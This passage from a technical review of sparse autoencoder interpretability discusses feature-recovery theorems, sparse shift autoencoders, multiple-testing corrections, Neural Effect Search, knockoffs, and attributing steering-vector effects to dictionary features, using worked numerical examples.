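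Real activations have no known features to check an SAE's features against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with baseline SAEs that had parts frozen at random values. One baseline had a random, fixed dictionary and another had random, fixed encoder weights. A third could adjust its directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting labelled concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits of the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

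The result shows that the usual scores are not enough to validate a dictionary. A coordinate that has a sensible label and steers the model as expected may still not be a feature that the model uses. The result does not show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so the third baseline can still learn a considerable amount.

### Tests with known concepts

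A more direct test uses text whose properties are known. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They controlled the correlation between two properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific domain, by repeating some kinds of sentence more often. They then compared several SAEs with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the labels, in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

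Probes identified the concepts best as long as the correlation stayed below about 0.9. Most SAE features responded to just one concept, but each concept was divided among many features. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. An intervention that strengthens positive sentiment could therefore appear as ten modest changes instead of one large one.

The results were worse when Mueller and colleagues intervened. They took the feature most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest training value, and used probes at the last layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all the others. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and the correlation. A typical score of 0.37 means the effects on the other concepts add up to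 2.7 times the effect on the intended one. There are seven to nine other concept values, so each changes on average by roughly a third as much as the intended one.

This test can't distinguish leakage from downstream changes, since later layers may connect sentiment with domain. The strong push may also have exaggerated the side effects. But the test provides causal evidence, which correlations can't. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction has a high enough cosine similarity with it, and they don't routinely test each one by intervening.

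### When an SAE provably recovers features

Several recent theorems state conditions under which SAEs find the true features. The strictest condition limits how many features can be active at once. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived an optimal SAE for a simplified model in which overlapping features point in opposing directions. This SAE recovers every feature only in the limit where at most one is active at a time.

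Cui and colleagues give an example in which three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 and the activation has two dimensions. The second and third features use the same dimension with opposite signs, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the readings are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. If an intervention raises the third feature by 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the activation becomes (0.5, −0.1) and the readings become 0.5, 0 and 0.1. The true effects are 0, 0 and 0.3, but the measured effects are 0, −0.2 and 0.1. Cui and colleagues reduce such errors by giving less weight in the training loss to activation dimensions that several features share.

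Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features at a time but limit how often any two occur together. Their conditions are as follows:

- Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature that is present has a reasonably large value on average.
- The directions are nearly orthogonal.
- For any two features i and j, j is present in much less than 1/√n of the activations that contain i, where n is the number of features.

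Data that meet these conditions determine the features up to order and scale, except that one feature may be split into several. They also proved that a simplified version of their training method finds the features if the directions are random. The method adjusts each coordinate's bias so that the coordinate fires on a chosen share of the data. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or about 6 per cent.

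For a model with 16,384 features, the theorem's limit is 0.8 per cent. Refusal would have to occur without an apology more than 99 per cent of the time, and so on for every other pair of features. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of dependence that makes feature effects hard to interpret.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a more modest goal. They ask only that two SAEs trained separately on the same data should agree, up to the order and sign of their coordinates. Two different answers can't both be the true one, so agreement is necessary for recovery, although two SAEs could agree and both be wrong. Their theorem requires a low reconstruction error, varied combinations of active features, and a dictionary D that roughly preserves length:

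(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The condition on length has to hold for readings z whose active coordinates come from any two activations in the data, so features that occur together must have nearly orthogonal directions. A stable dictionary isn't enough without this condition, because for some dictionaries, two encoders can provably reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features.

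For SAEs with 40 active features trained on Pythia-160M, the standard TopK design gave an overlap of 0.40 between separate runs, measured as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Two runs therefore agreed on about 23 of the 40 features active on an average token. Allowing negative readings, so that one coordinate can represent both a property and its opposite, raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40. Adding a penalty that enforces the condition on length gave 0.53. A more powerful encoder achieved almost perfect agreement on artificial data, but on Pythia it had the lowest agreement between runs, despite having the best reconstruction.

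Another way to meet such conditions is to change the language model. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a model around a fixed SAE until the model's activations are sparse combinations of the dictionary's directions. The readings are then unique, but they describe the fine-tuned model, so effects measured in it may differ from those in the original.

### Learning a dictionary from differences

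All these theorems except the one for extreme sparsity need nearly orthogonal directions, at least for features that occur together. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by placing conditions on the data instead. Its method learns from pairs of texts that differ in only some properties. In the paper's example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each express five concepts but differ in three: the opening adjective, the colour and the texture.

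Suppose that activations are a linear function of the concepts, h = Ac, and write h̃ and c̃ for the second text of a pair. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels every concept that the two texts share:

Δ = h̃ − h = A(c̃ − c) = A_V s

Here V is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, s contains their changes, and A_V contains their directions. V can be much smaller than the full set of concepts in the model.

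A sparse shift autoencoder encodes and decodes these differences:

r(Δ) = W_e(Δ − b_d) + b_e

Δ̂ = W_d r(Δ) + b_d

Unlike an ordinary SAE, it has no ReLU. Changing a text from English to French can therefore give a positive reading and the reverse change a negative one. Training minimises the average of ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² subject to a limit on the average number of nonzero readings:

E‖r(Δ)‖₀ ≤ β

The columns of W_d are the dictionary, and each can serve as a steering vector. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

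1. The activations are linear in the concepts.
2. The directions in A_V are linearly independent, so V can't contain more concepts than the activation has dimensions.
3. The changes s span all |V| dimensions.
4. For any two concepts in V, some pairs change the first without the second, and others change the second without the first. When several concepts change together, the sizes of their changes vary continuously.

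The first proposition uses only the first three assumptions and doesn't need the limit on nonzero readings. Perfect reconstruction is possible, since the decoder could be A_V and the encoder its pseudoinverse. Every optimal solution must therefore reconstruct perfectly. If R is the encoder's matrix and Q the decoder's, this means QRA_V s = A_V s for all observed changes. Because these span the whole space, QRA_V = A_V. The matrix RA_V is then square and invertible, and if we call its inverse L, we get

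Q = A_V L and r(Δ) = L⁻¹s.

This is only linear identifiability, so each steering vector may still change every concept in V.

The second proposition adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the true average number of changed concepts. L can then only reorder and rescale the concepts. The proof works by counting nonzero readings and builds on earlier work by Lachapelle and others. Suppose refusal and apology change in 100 pairs as shown below. We can compare the true coordinates with a version whose refusal coordinate is refusal plus half of apology.

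| What changes | Pairs | Nonzero readings, true coordinates | Nonzero readings, mixed coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Apology alone | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 190 | 195 |

The mixed version exceeds the limit because its refusal coordinate also changes when only apology changes. Refusal and apology are strongly correlated here, but a few exceptions are enough to separate them. If they changed together in all 100 pairs, both versions would have 200 nonzero readings and there would be no reason to prefer the true one. The requirement for continuous sizes rules out exact cancellation. Without it, refusal could always rise by 1 while apology fell by 2, in which case the mixed coordinate would read zero in those pairs and the mixed version would look sparser than the true one.

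The margin in this example is small, at 1.90 nonzero readings per pair against 1.95. The theorem assumes unlimited data, whereas a real training run might easily miss such a small difference. Training also replaces the count of nonzero readings with the sum of their absolute values, which the theorem doesn't cover. The right β is also unknown, so Joshi and colleagues train with several random seeds and keep a setting at which the runs agree well.

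They suggest pairing any two prompts drawn at random from a dataset in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the second assumption. Two unrelated texts can differ in almost anything, so over a large dataset V would include nearly every concept the model has. The guarantee covers at most as many changing concepts as an activation has dimensions, which is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. The method is easier to justify for pairs that differ in a limited range of ways.

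### Recovery scores on language models

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Their score is the mean correlation coefficient, calculated with the labelled concepts as the true variables. The results for Gemma were:

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Best SAE trained from scratch | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
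| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The large advantage is on correlated concepts, where the new method scores 0.90 and GemmaScope scores 0.58. This dataset pairs English occupation names with their French or German translations. The two concepts are the change to French and the change to German, and each pair involves only one of them. Their directions probably overlap, since both lead away from English, so the test shows that the method can separate overlapping directions. It gives much less evidence about concepts that usually change together, like refusal and apology in the example. The advantage almost disappears on Pythia, where the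 new method scores 0.71 and an existing SAE scores 0.70.

For refusal on Gemma, the new method scores 0.62 and GemmaScope scores 0.61. Scores vary by about 0.04 between training runs, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. A linear probe reaches 0.90, so the information is in the activations, but neither dictionary isolates it in one coordinate. For sycophancy on Pythia, the existing SAE scores 0.49 and the new method 0.43. Datasets in which only one concept changes, such as English to French, can't test whether a method separates concepts, because V contains no other concept to mix in.

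The results of Mueller and colleagues offer some independent support. As they raised the correlation between two concepts, the scores of sparse shift autoencoders stayed level, even at a correlation of 1, while those of other methods fell. The theorem can't explain the result at a correlation of 1 if the two concepts changed together in every training pair. In steering, the shift autoencoders were no more selective than the best ordinary SAEs.

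Joshi and colleagues also steered text with the directions they had learned. A direction learned from job titles in English and French transferred to words for household objects better than SAE directions did. Their gender direction needed less strength than GemmaScope's to make Gemma use female pronouns.

They don't claim to beat SAEs in general. They call their evidence preliminary, left out large-scale benchmarks, and want tests on more complex data and harder tasks. They also acknowledge that their theorem assumes exactly one dictionary coordinate per changing concept. Nobody knows that number for ordinary text, so they made the dictionary as wide as the activation. In a separate test on the small word datasets, making the dictionary wider than the number of concepts reduced the recovery score from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 but made steering more accurate. They therefore warn that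 the recovery score alone is a poor guide to how well a direction will steer.

### Matching the dictionary to the question

If the question is simply what a steering vector changed, an existing SAE is the better starting point, because a dictionary trained on pairs that vary in ten properties can't reveal a change in an eleventh. Among the SAEs available for a layer, the evidence favours one whose L0 is not too low. A second SAE, trained from a different seed, can show which effects depend on the training run. Finding no effect on a rare property means little with either SAE, because the dictionary may have no coordinate for that property.

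If the properties are known in advance and labelled examples exist, few methods work better than a probe. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods in this situation. For example, whether a vector changes refusal, apology or both can be tested by training a probe for each. The labelled examples should include refusals without apologies and apologies without refusals, because even probes did badly when two concepts almost always appeared together.

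A sparse shift autoencoder suits a case between these two, where the range of relevant properties is known but labels are expensive. To study a refusal vector, one could collect pairs of replies that differ in whether they refuse, apologise, mention the law or sound formal, and make sure that each property sometimes changes without the others. The pairs should come from different texts rather than from runs with and without the vector, because the vector adds the same shift each time and the differences would span only one dimension. For fine-tuning, a related option is a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from two models.

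Mayne and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE misrepresents a steering vector because it was trained to decompose activations. A shift autoencoder is better suited to measuring effects because it is trained to decompose differences. It has no threshold that could hide a small effect, and it detects decreases as clearly as increases. Its encoder is linear apart from its biases, so the average of its readings equals its reading of the average difference.

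Using it this way takes two adjustments. The first is to subtract b_e − W_e b_d, the reading for an unchanged activation, which may not be zero. The second is needed to measure the size of an effect. The published version normalises each difference before encoding it, so a difference twice as large in the same direction would give the same reading unless the original scale is recorded and restored.

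To check how much of the change either kind of dictionary misses, one can rebuild the change in the activation from the changes in the readings. If the activation moved by a distance of 10 and the rebuilt change is off by 6, the dictionary has missed 36 per cent of the squared change, and the missing part may include the property the vector was meant to affect. A small remainder doesn't show that the features are the right ones, since the SAEs that explained 71 per cent of the variance had mostly wrong directions.

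## Testing thousands of features for an effect

With a dictionary of 16,384 features, one intervention produces 16,384 estimated effects, most of which will differ from zero at least slightly. There are good statistical methods for deciding which of these differences are more than noise, but they don't filter out leakage, which is a small change in the reading of a feature that mainly represents something other than what the intervention changed. These changes are real, so more data makes them easier to detect.

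### Correcting for many tests

One can test a single feature by dividing its estimated effect by its standard error. If the true effect is zero, this ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 per cent of the time, so 1.96 is the usual cutoff. But if an intervention affected none of 16,384 features, about 819 would still pass. Korznikov and colleagues partly attribute their random baselines' good scores to the same problem, since among tens of thousands of coordinates, some will match a labelled concept by chance.

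The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, this raises the cutoff to 4.67 standard errors. The probability of any false positive is then at most 5 per cent, however the features depend on one another. But the test now misses a real effect whose estimate is four standard errors from zero.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It tolerates some false positives and limits their expected share, the false discovery rate:

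FDR = E[false discoveries / all discoveries]

It is common in exploratory work for this reason, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes. The procedure uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Given m p-values and a chosen rate q, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k features. Suppose five of ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. With q at 5 per cent, the limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so four features pass. Bonferroni would apply the limit of 0.005 to all ten and accept two. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or depend on one another only positively,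 but features may not meet this condition.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used this procedure on Qwen 2.5 7B with 400 short medical cases, 144 of them hazardous. They compared feature readings between hazardous and benign cases, not between runs with and without an intervention. Of 16,384 features, 3,695 passed at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent. No more than about 185 of these are expected to be false discoveries, so thousands of readings differed between the two groups. But these features may not all be specific to medical danger. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages, so a feature that responds to a physician's prose would also pass.

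Basu and colleagues then set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level when the model recognised a hazard. The model still missed all 79 hazards it had missed before. Steering random features also changed nothing, so the failure may be due to the steering method or to the dictionary, in which an average of 1,455 features were active per token.

### Why more data makes leakage worse

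Mencattini and colleagues call this problem the paradox of exploratory causal inference. As an experiment gains statistical power, its list of significant features becomes less informative, because it eventually includes every feature that responds even slightly to an affected property.

Suppose the intervention affects r properties, and let v_kj be the average change in coordinate j when property k switches from absent to present. The leakage set contains every coordinate j for which |v_kj| is at least some small ε for at least one affected property k. The leakage index is the share of the dictionary's coordinates that are in this set. A perfect dictionary would have r coordinates in the set, one for each affected property.

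Their two theorems describe two ways of making an experiment more powerful:

1. Keep the intervention fixed and increase the sample size n. The probability that every coordinate with an effect of at least ε is significant approaches 1.
2. Keep n fixed and multiply all effects by a factor s. The same happens as s increases.

Both results hold with or without the Bonferroni correction. The test statistic for coordinate j is centred on √n τ_j/σ, where σ measures the noise, so it increases without limit in both cases as n grows. The Bonferroni cutoff depends only on the number of tests m and rises slowly, roughly as √(2 log m). Mencattini and colleagues say that the number of significant coordinates approaches the size of the leakage set. Strictly, coordinates with effects smaller than ε also pass eventually, and the correction still allows an occasional false positive, but neither point makes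 the correction effective.

In the simulation, one coordinate measures the affected property exactly, and every other coordinate equals 1 per cent of the property plus noise with variance 1. If the intervention shifts the property by 1, each of the other coordinates has a true effect of 0.01. With n samples split equally between the two conditions, the standard error is 2/√n, so this effect reaches a cutoff of c standard errors when n = (2c/0.01)².

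| Test | Cutoff | Samples at which a leaked effect of 0.01 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 154,000 |
| Bonferroni, 16,384 features | 4.67 | 870,000 |
| Bonferroni, 73,728 features | 4.97 | 990,000 |

With the correction, the failure therefore takes only about six times as many samples to appear. At 870,000 samples, a leaked feature passes about half the time, and at 1.6 million it passes about 95 per cent of the time. Few medical trials are close to this size, but studies of language models can reach it. At 50 tokens each, 870,000 prompts contain about 44 million tokens, fewer than the 50 million that Song and colleagues used to train their model of concepts in Pythia-160M.

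The second theorem applies to anyone who increases the strength of a steering vector to get a clearer result. With 500 prompts in each condition and the same noise, an effect has to exceed 0.30 to pass the Bonferroni cutoff for 16,384 features. If a coordinate picks up a tenth of a refusal effect, raising refusal by 2 shifts the coordinate by 0.2, which is below the cutoff, but raising refusal by 4 shifts it by 0.4, which is above the cutoff.

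### A sparse prior on the measured effects

If few mechanisms change, it seems natural to begin with the assumption that most feature effects are zero. A common prior of this kind gives each effect a probability π of being nonzero. Nonzero effects follow a wide normal distribution, the slab, and all the others are exactly zero. For an estimate τ̂ with standard error s and a slab with standard deviation 0.5, Bayes' rule gives

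P(τ ≠ 0 | τ̂) = π N(τ̂; 0, 0.25 + s²) / [π N(τ̂; 0, 0.25 + s²) + (1 − π) N(τ̂; 0, s²)],

where N(τ̂; 0, V) is the density at τ̂ of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V. Let π be 0.001, so that one expects about 16 affected features out of 16,384. For an estimate of 0.03, the probability depends on the standard error:

| Standard error | Estimate divided by standard error | Probability that the effect is nonzero |
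|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0.006 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 0.003 | 10 | nearly 1 |

The last row uses about 11 times as many samples as the first. The estimate is the same and still tiny, but the prior no longer outweighs the evidence for it. This result is correct if the question is whether the effect is exactly zero, which is what the prior is set up to test. A leaked effect is not exactly zero, so enough data will always outweigh the prior, much as more cells made the masks in sVAE+ and SAMS-VAE denser.

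The prior works better if "no effect" means "an effect of about the size that leakage produces". If a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 replaces the exact zero, the probability that an estimate of 0.03 reflects a genuine effect stays near 0.0001 however small the standard error becomes. The right standard deviation is hard to choose because leakage grows with the effect that causes it, so a value that suits one steering strength is too small at twice that strength. A fraction of the largest effects in the same experiment is a better choice, but no single standard deviation can separate a leaked effect of 0.3 from a genuine effect of 0.1.

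Mencattini and colleagues tested a related form of sparsity on images. They trained a classifier to predict from all the coordinates whether a sample had received the treatment, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They then counted the coordinates with nonzero weights as affected. With enough data, this method found all the true effects but also selected many leaked ones. It helped somewhat to refit the classifier on many subsamples and keep only the coordinates selected in at least 60 per cent of them.

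### Neural Effect Search

Mencattini and colleagues' own solution uses the fact that a leaked effect should disappear once one accounts for the effect it leaks from. Neural Effect Search (NES) starts with an empty list S and does the following:

1. Estimate the effect on every coordinate that is not in S, and test it.
2. Keep those with a p-value below α/m, where m is the number of coordinates tested in this round.
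3. If none remain, stop and return S.
4. Otherwise, add the coordinate with the largest absolute effect to S.
5. Divide the samples into groups, or strata, according to their readings on the coordinates in S, and return to step 1, now comparing treated with untreated samples only within each stratum.

The published version splits the samples into strata at the median of each selected coordinate and drops any stratum that lacks either treated or untreated samples. It then averages the differences between treated and untreated samples in the remaining strata, weighted by stratum size. An optional step subtracts the predictions of a regression on the selected coordinates, which improved precision in small samples.

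Suppose an intervention raises the share of texts containing a refusal from 20 to 80 per cent. Coordinate A is 1 when a text contains a refusal and 0 otherwise. Coordinate B represents something else but also picks up refusal slightly, so it is 0.2 on texts containing a refusal.

| | Treated | Untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all texts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B, all texts | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
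| B, texts where A = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, texts where A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test with enough data reports both coordinates. NES selects A, finds no remaining effect on B, and stops.

The example depends on A measuring refusal perfectly. If A is wrong on 10 per cent of refusals and 10 per cent of other texts, the treated texts with A = 1 still contain more refusals than the untreated texts with A = 1. The adjusted effect on B is then 0.056, nearly half the original 0.12. With a large enough sample this effect would be significant, so the paradox would remain even after adjusting for A.

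The consistency theorem for NES rules this out by assumption. It says that as n increases, the probability that NES returns exactly one main coordinate for each affected property approaches 1. Besides randomised treatment, samples that don't affect one another and finite variances, it requires the following:

- The r properties affect the coordinates in linearly independent patterns.
- Each affected property has its own main coordinate, which responds to it more than to any other affected property, and the largest effect in the whole dictionary is on one of these main coordinates.
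- Stratifying on the selected coordinates removes everything that the properties already found contribute to other coordinates, with a bias that is at most ε and vanishes once all r are found. The main coordinates' advantage over the rest must exceed 2ε.

The dictionary may therefore leak widely, but it must come close to separating the affected properties. Mencattini and colleagues call this their strongest assumption.

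The proof also has a gap. It requires the largest effect to be on a main coordinate in every round. This is said to follow from the first round because removing an effect can only shrink the others, but removing an effect can also enlarge them. Suppose that an intervention raises the refusal coordinate by 1 and the apology coordinate by 0.5. A third coordinate rises by 0.9 because of refusal and falls by 0.8 because of apology, for a total of 0.1. NES correctly selects refusal first. After it accounts for refusal, the third coordinate has an adjusted effect of −0.8, which is larger in magnitude than apology's 0.5, so NES wrongly selects the third coordinate next.

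### The bias from stratifying on an outcome

Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable as wholes, but not within strata defined by something the treatment changed. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, and coordinate A rises by 1 when the prompt is harmful and by 1 when the steering vector is applied. Coordinate B depends only on whether the prompt is harmful, so the vector has no effect on it.

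| Prompt | Vector | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | absent | 0 | 0 |
| harmful | absent | 1 | 1 |
| harmless | present | 1 | 0 |
| harmful | present | 2 | 1 |

The four cases are equally common. NES selects A and splits the samples at A's median of 1. The last row is alone in the upper stratum, so NES drops it. In the lower stratum, B averages 0 with the vector and 0.5 without it, which gives a false effect of −0.5. Statisticians call this collider bias because the vector and the prompt are both causes of A, the variable that defines the strata.

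The theorem assumes that this bias is small. Mencattini and colleagues point out that when it isn't, NES will select the coordinate responsible, after which the bias disappears. In this example, that coordinate is B, so NES would report B as affected, although the vector never changed it.

### Trials with faces and ants

Mencattini and colleagues tested NES in two settings, neither of which involved a language model. The first used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. They simulated trials that assigned the treatment by coin flip, and they set how much it raised the probabilities of wearing glasses and of wearing a hat. Smiling also affected the probability of wearing glasses. They then matched each simulated person to a real photograph with the same attributes, passed the photograph through an image model, and encoded the result with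 an SAE of 9,216 coordinates. For each attribute, the correct answer was the coordinate that best predicted it.

With more samples or larger effects, every method eventually found both coordinates. But the uncorrected tests, Bonferroni and false discovery rate control also returned more and more leaked coordinates, so their precision collapsed. NES kept both precision and recall high. When Mencattini and colleagues gave each method the true number of effects, two, NES usually found both. The other methods got at most half right, because the second-largest effect in the dictionary was leakage from the first. When the treatment had no effect, NES, Bonferroni and false discovery rate control returned essentially nothing.

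This is good evidence that accounting for the largest effects helps. The coordinates NES had to find were also imperfect measures, with F1 scores of 0.84 for hats and 0.75 for glasses, so some leakage should have survived the stratification. Samples of up to a few thousand photographs were evidently too small to reveal it. The result therefore doesn't show how NES would do with the hundreds of thousands of samples a language model can supply.

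The result also depended on the SAE. The main SAE kept a fixed number of the largest readings. When Mencattini and colleagues switched to JumpReLU, which gives each coordinate its own threshold, the best coordinate for detecting hats had an F1 score of only 0.27, and NES, like the other methods, had a precision of zero. They consider that comparison invalid because no coordinate stood out as the right answer. This is still a reason for caution with language models, because GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, and Mueller and colleagues found that a concept in a language model is typically divided among many features.

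The second setting was a real experiment in which biologists filmed groups of three ants after exposing them to a treatment or a control substance. The SAE had 4,608 coordinates, and there were 44 videos. NES returned two coordinates, one of which responded to grooming, a behaviour that earlier studies using hand-labelled data had already found to be affected. The other responded to a black mark in the background. By chance, every video with that mark in view had the same treatment, so the association was present in the data but unrelated to the ants.

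Of all 4,608 coordinates, the grooming one predicted grooming best (F1 of 0.40), and NES would have been very unlikely to pick it at random. It is harder to explain why NES stopped after two coordinates. Mencattini and colleagues ran it without the Bonferroni correction because the sample was so small. If the tests were independent, about 230 of the 4,608 would then pass by chance in each round, so we would expect NES to select many more coordinates unless most were inactive or closely correlated. The researchers recommend using the method to suggest hypotheses that experts may have missed, then testing each with a conventional study.

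### Knockoffs

NES accounts for selected features one at a time, while Model-X knockoffs, another statistical method, account for all the features at once. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the language model Pythia-70M to find features associated with the sentiment of film reviews.

For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do, but the method generates them without looking at the labels. If a feature says nothing about sentiment that the other features don't already say, it is no more useful than its copy. Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the features and copies together, with a penalty that favours zero weights, and compared the weights β_j and β̃_j of each feature and its copy:

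W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

For a feature that adds nothing, W_j is as likely to be −0.2 as 0.2. The number of features with W_j at or below −t therefore estimates how many false discoveries lie at or above t. The method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences and set q to 0.1. The dictionary had 32,768 features, but estimating their correlations requires more sentences than features, so he kept the 512 with the highest average readings. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features could have been at or below −0.158, since (11 + 1)/129 is 0.093 and (12 + 1)/129 is just over 0.1.

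The guarantee is that, on average, at most 10 per cent of the selected features carry no information about the label beyond what the other 511 carry. This is more useful against leakage than the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, because a feature that only duplicates another adds nothing once the other is in the classifier. But the other feature must be among the 512 and measure its property well. A rare feature that Enkhbayar left out can leak into several that he kept, and each of them could then count as a true discovery.

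The guarantee also requires copies drawn from the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE readings are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of his three highest-ranked features was active on only about 5 per cent of inputs. Its copy would almost never be exactly zero, which makes the two easy to tell apart, so the 10 per cent is at best approximate. He also concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry sentiment information and the rest are noise. The test doesn't show that the rest are noise, because a feature can fail it for lack of data.

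Passing the test doesn't show that the model uses a feature, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* objects that controlling selection errors doesn't test the effect of intervening. In its example, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 39 features in Gemma-2-9B. When the model was completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after their main analysis, so it is only an illustration. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested the 150 features most strongly associated with concepts in each of several SAEs, using separate data to name the features and to intervene on them. A strong association only partly supported the causal role that the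 name suggested.

### What changes with paired runs

Running each prompt with and without a steering vector removes one of the problems in the ant trial. Both conditions contain the same prompts, so something like the background mark can't be more common in one than in the other.

However, the paradox appears with far fewer samples here. If the change in a leaky feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, a mean change of 0.01 reaches the Bonferroni cutoff for 16,384 features with about 2,200 prompts instead of 870,000 samples. At the steering layer, on fixed text, a feature that stays above its threshold changes by the same amount every time, so its standard error is zero and any nonzero change is significant. A p-value is useful here for ruling out noise, but whether a feature is worth attention has to depend on the size of the effect.

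Paired runs also allow a better version of NES, which would account for the change in the selected feature rather than its reading. In the example with harmful and harmless prompts, the vector changes A by 1 and B by 0 on both kinds of prompt, so no grouping of the prompts can produce a false effect on B. A leaky coordinate would change by a fixed fraction of the change in A, so regressing one change on the other would give an intercept of zero, as it did for downstream changes.

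The regression still fails if the changes in A and B are largest on the same prompts for separate reasons. If A always changes by 0.5 and B by 0.1, the data also can't show whether B's change is leakage or a separate effect.

Even a perfect version of NES would find affected features rather than targets. In the chain where the treatment effects were 1, 2 and −2, it would start with one of the two downstream variables because their effects are larger in magnitude. In the experiment by Chalnev and colleagues, it would not start with the month feature whose direction they added. The number of strata also limits NES, because splitting ten selected features at their medians gives up to 1,024 strata.

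Knockoffs are harder to adapt. One could use the presence of the vector as the label and test which features help predict it. But the method needs independent samples, and two runs of the same prompt aren't independent, so each prompt could appear in only one condition. Collider bias also returns. In the table with the four cases, A and B together show whether the vector is present, because A − B is 1 with it and 0 without it. B would therefore count as a true discovery, even though the vector doesn't affect it.

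With a language model, one can also measure leakage directly instead of inferring it from the experiment. Mencattini and colleagues write the effects on the coordinates as τ = V × (effects on the properties), where V contains the responses v_kj. They can't observe V in a trial with ants, but an experimenter can add one dictionary direction at a time and record how every coordinate responds. Suppose that a push that raises the refusal coordinate by 1 also raises the apology coordinate by 0.2, and that a push that raises the apology coordinate by 1 raises the refusal coordinate by 0.1. If a steering vector raises the two readings by 2 and 0.4, its effects r on refusal and a on apology satisfy

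r + 0.1a = 2 and 0.2r + a = 0.4,

so r is 2 and a is 0. The whole change in the apology reading was leakage. This calculation assumes that readings respond in proportion to the push, which fails near a threshold, and that the dictionary's directions correspond to the properties. It is cleanest at the steering layer. At later layers, the measured responses also include whatever refusal does to apology inside the model, so subtracting them removes downstream changes along with the leakage.

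## Attributing a steering vector's effects to features

The encoder's weights determine part of a dictionary's response to a steering vector, so finding that part requires no experiment. The rest depends on what later layers do with the altered activation.

### What the dictionary reads at the steered layer

Let w_j be the row of W_e that belongs to feature j, and b_j the feature's bias. Without steering, the input to the feature's ReLU is w_j·h + b_j. Adding αv to the activation raises that input by α w_j·v on every prompt, so the reading changes by

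Δz_j = ReLU(w_j·h + b_j + α w_j·v) − ReLU(w_j·h + b_j).

A feature that is active in both runs changes by exactly α w_j·v. One whose input stays below zero in both doesn't change at all, and one that crosses zero changes only by the part above it. Suppose v has length one and meets three features:

| Feature | w_j·v | Input without v | Reading without v | Reading at α = 4 | Reading at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
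| Aligned with v | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Slightly overlapping | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Inactive | 0.3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

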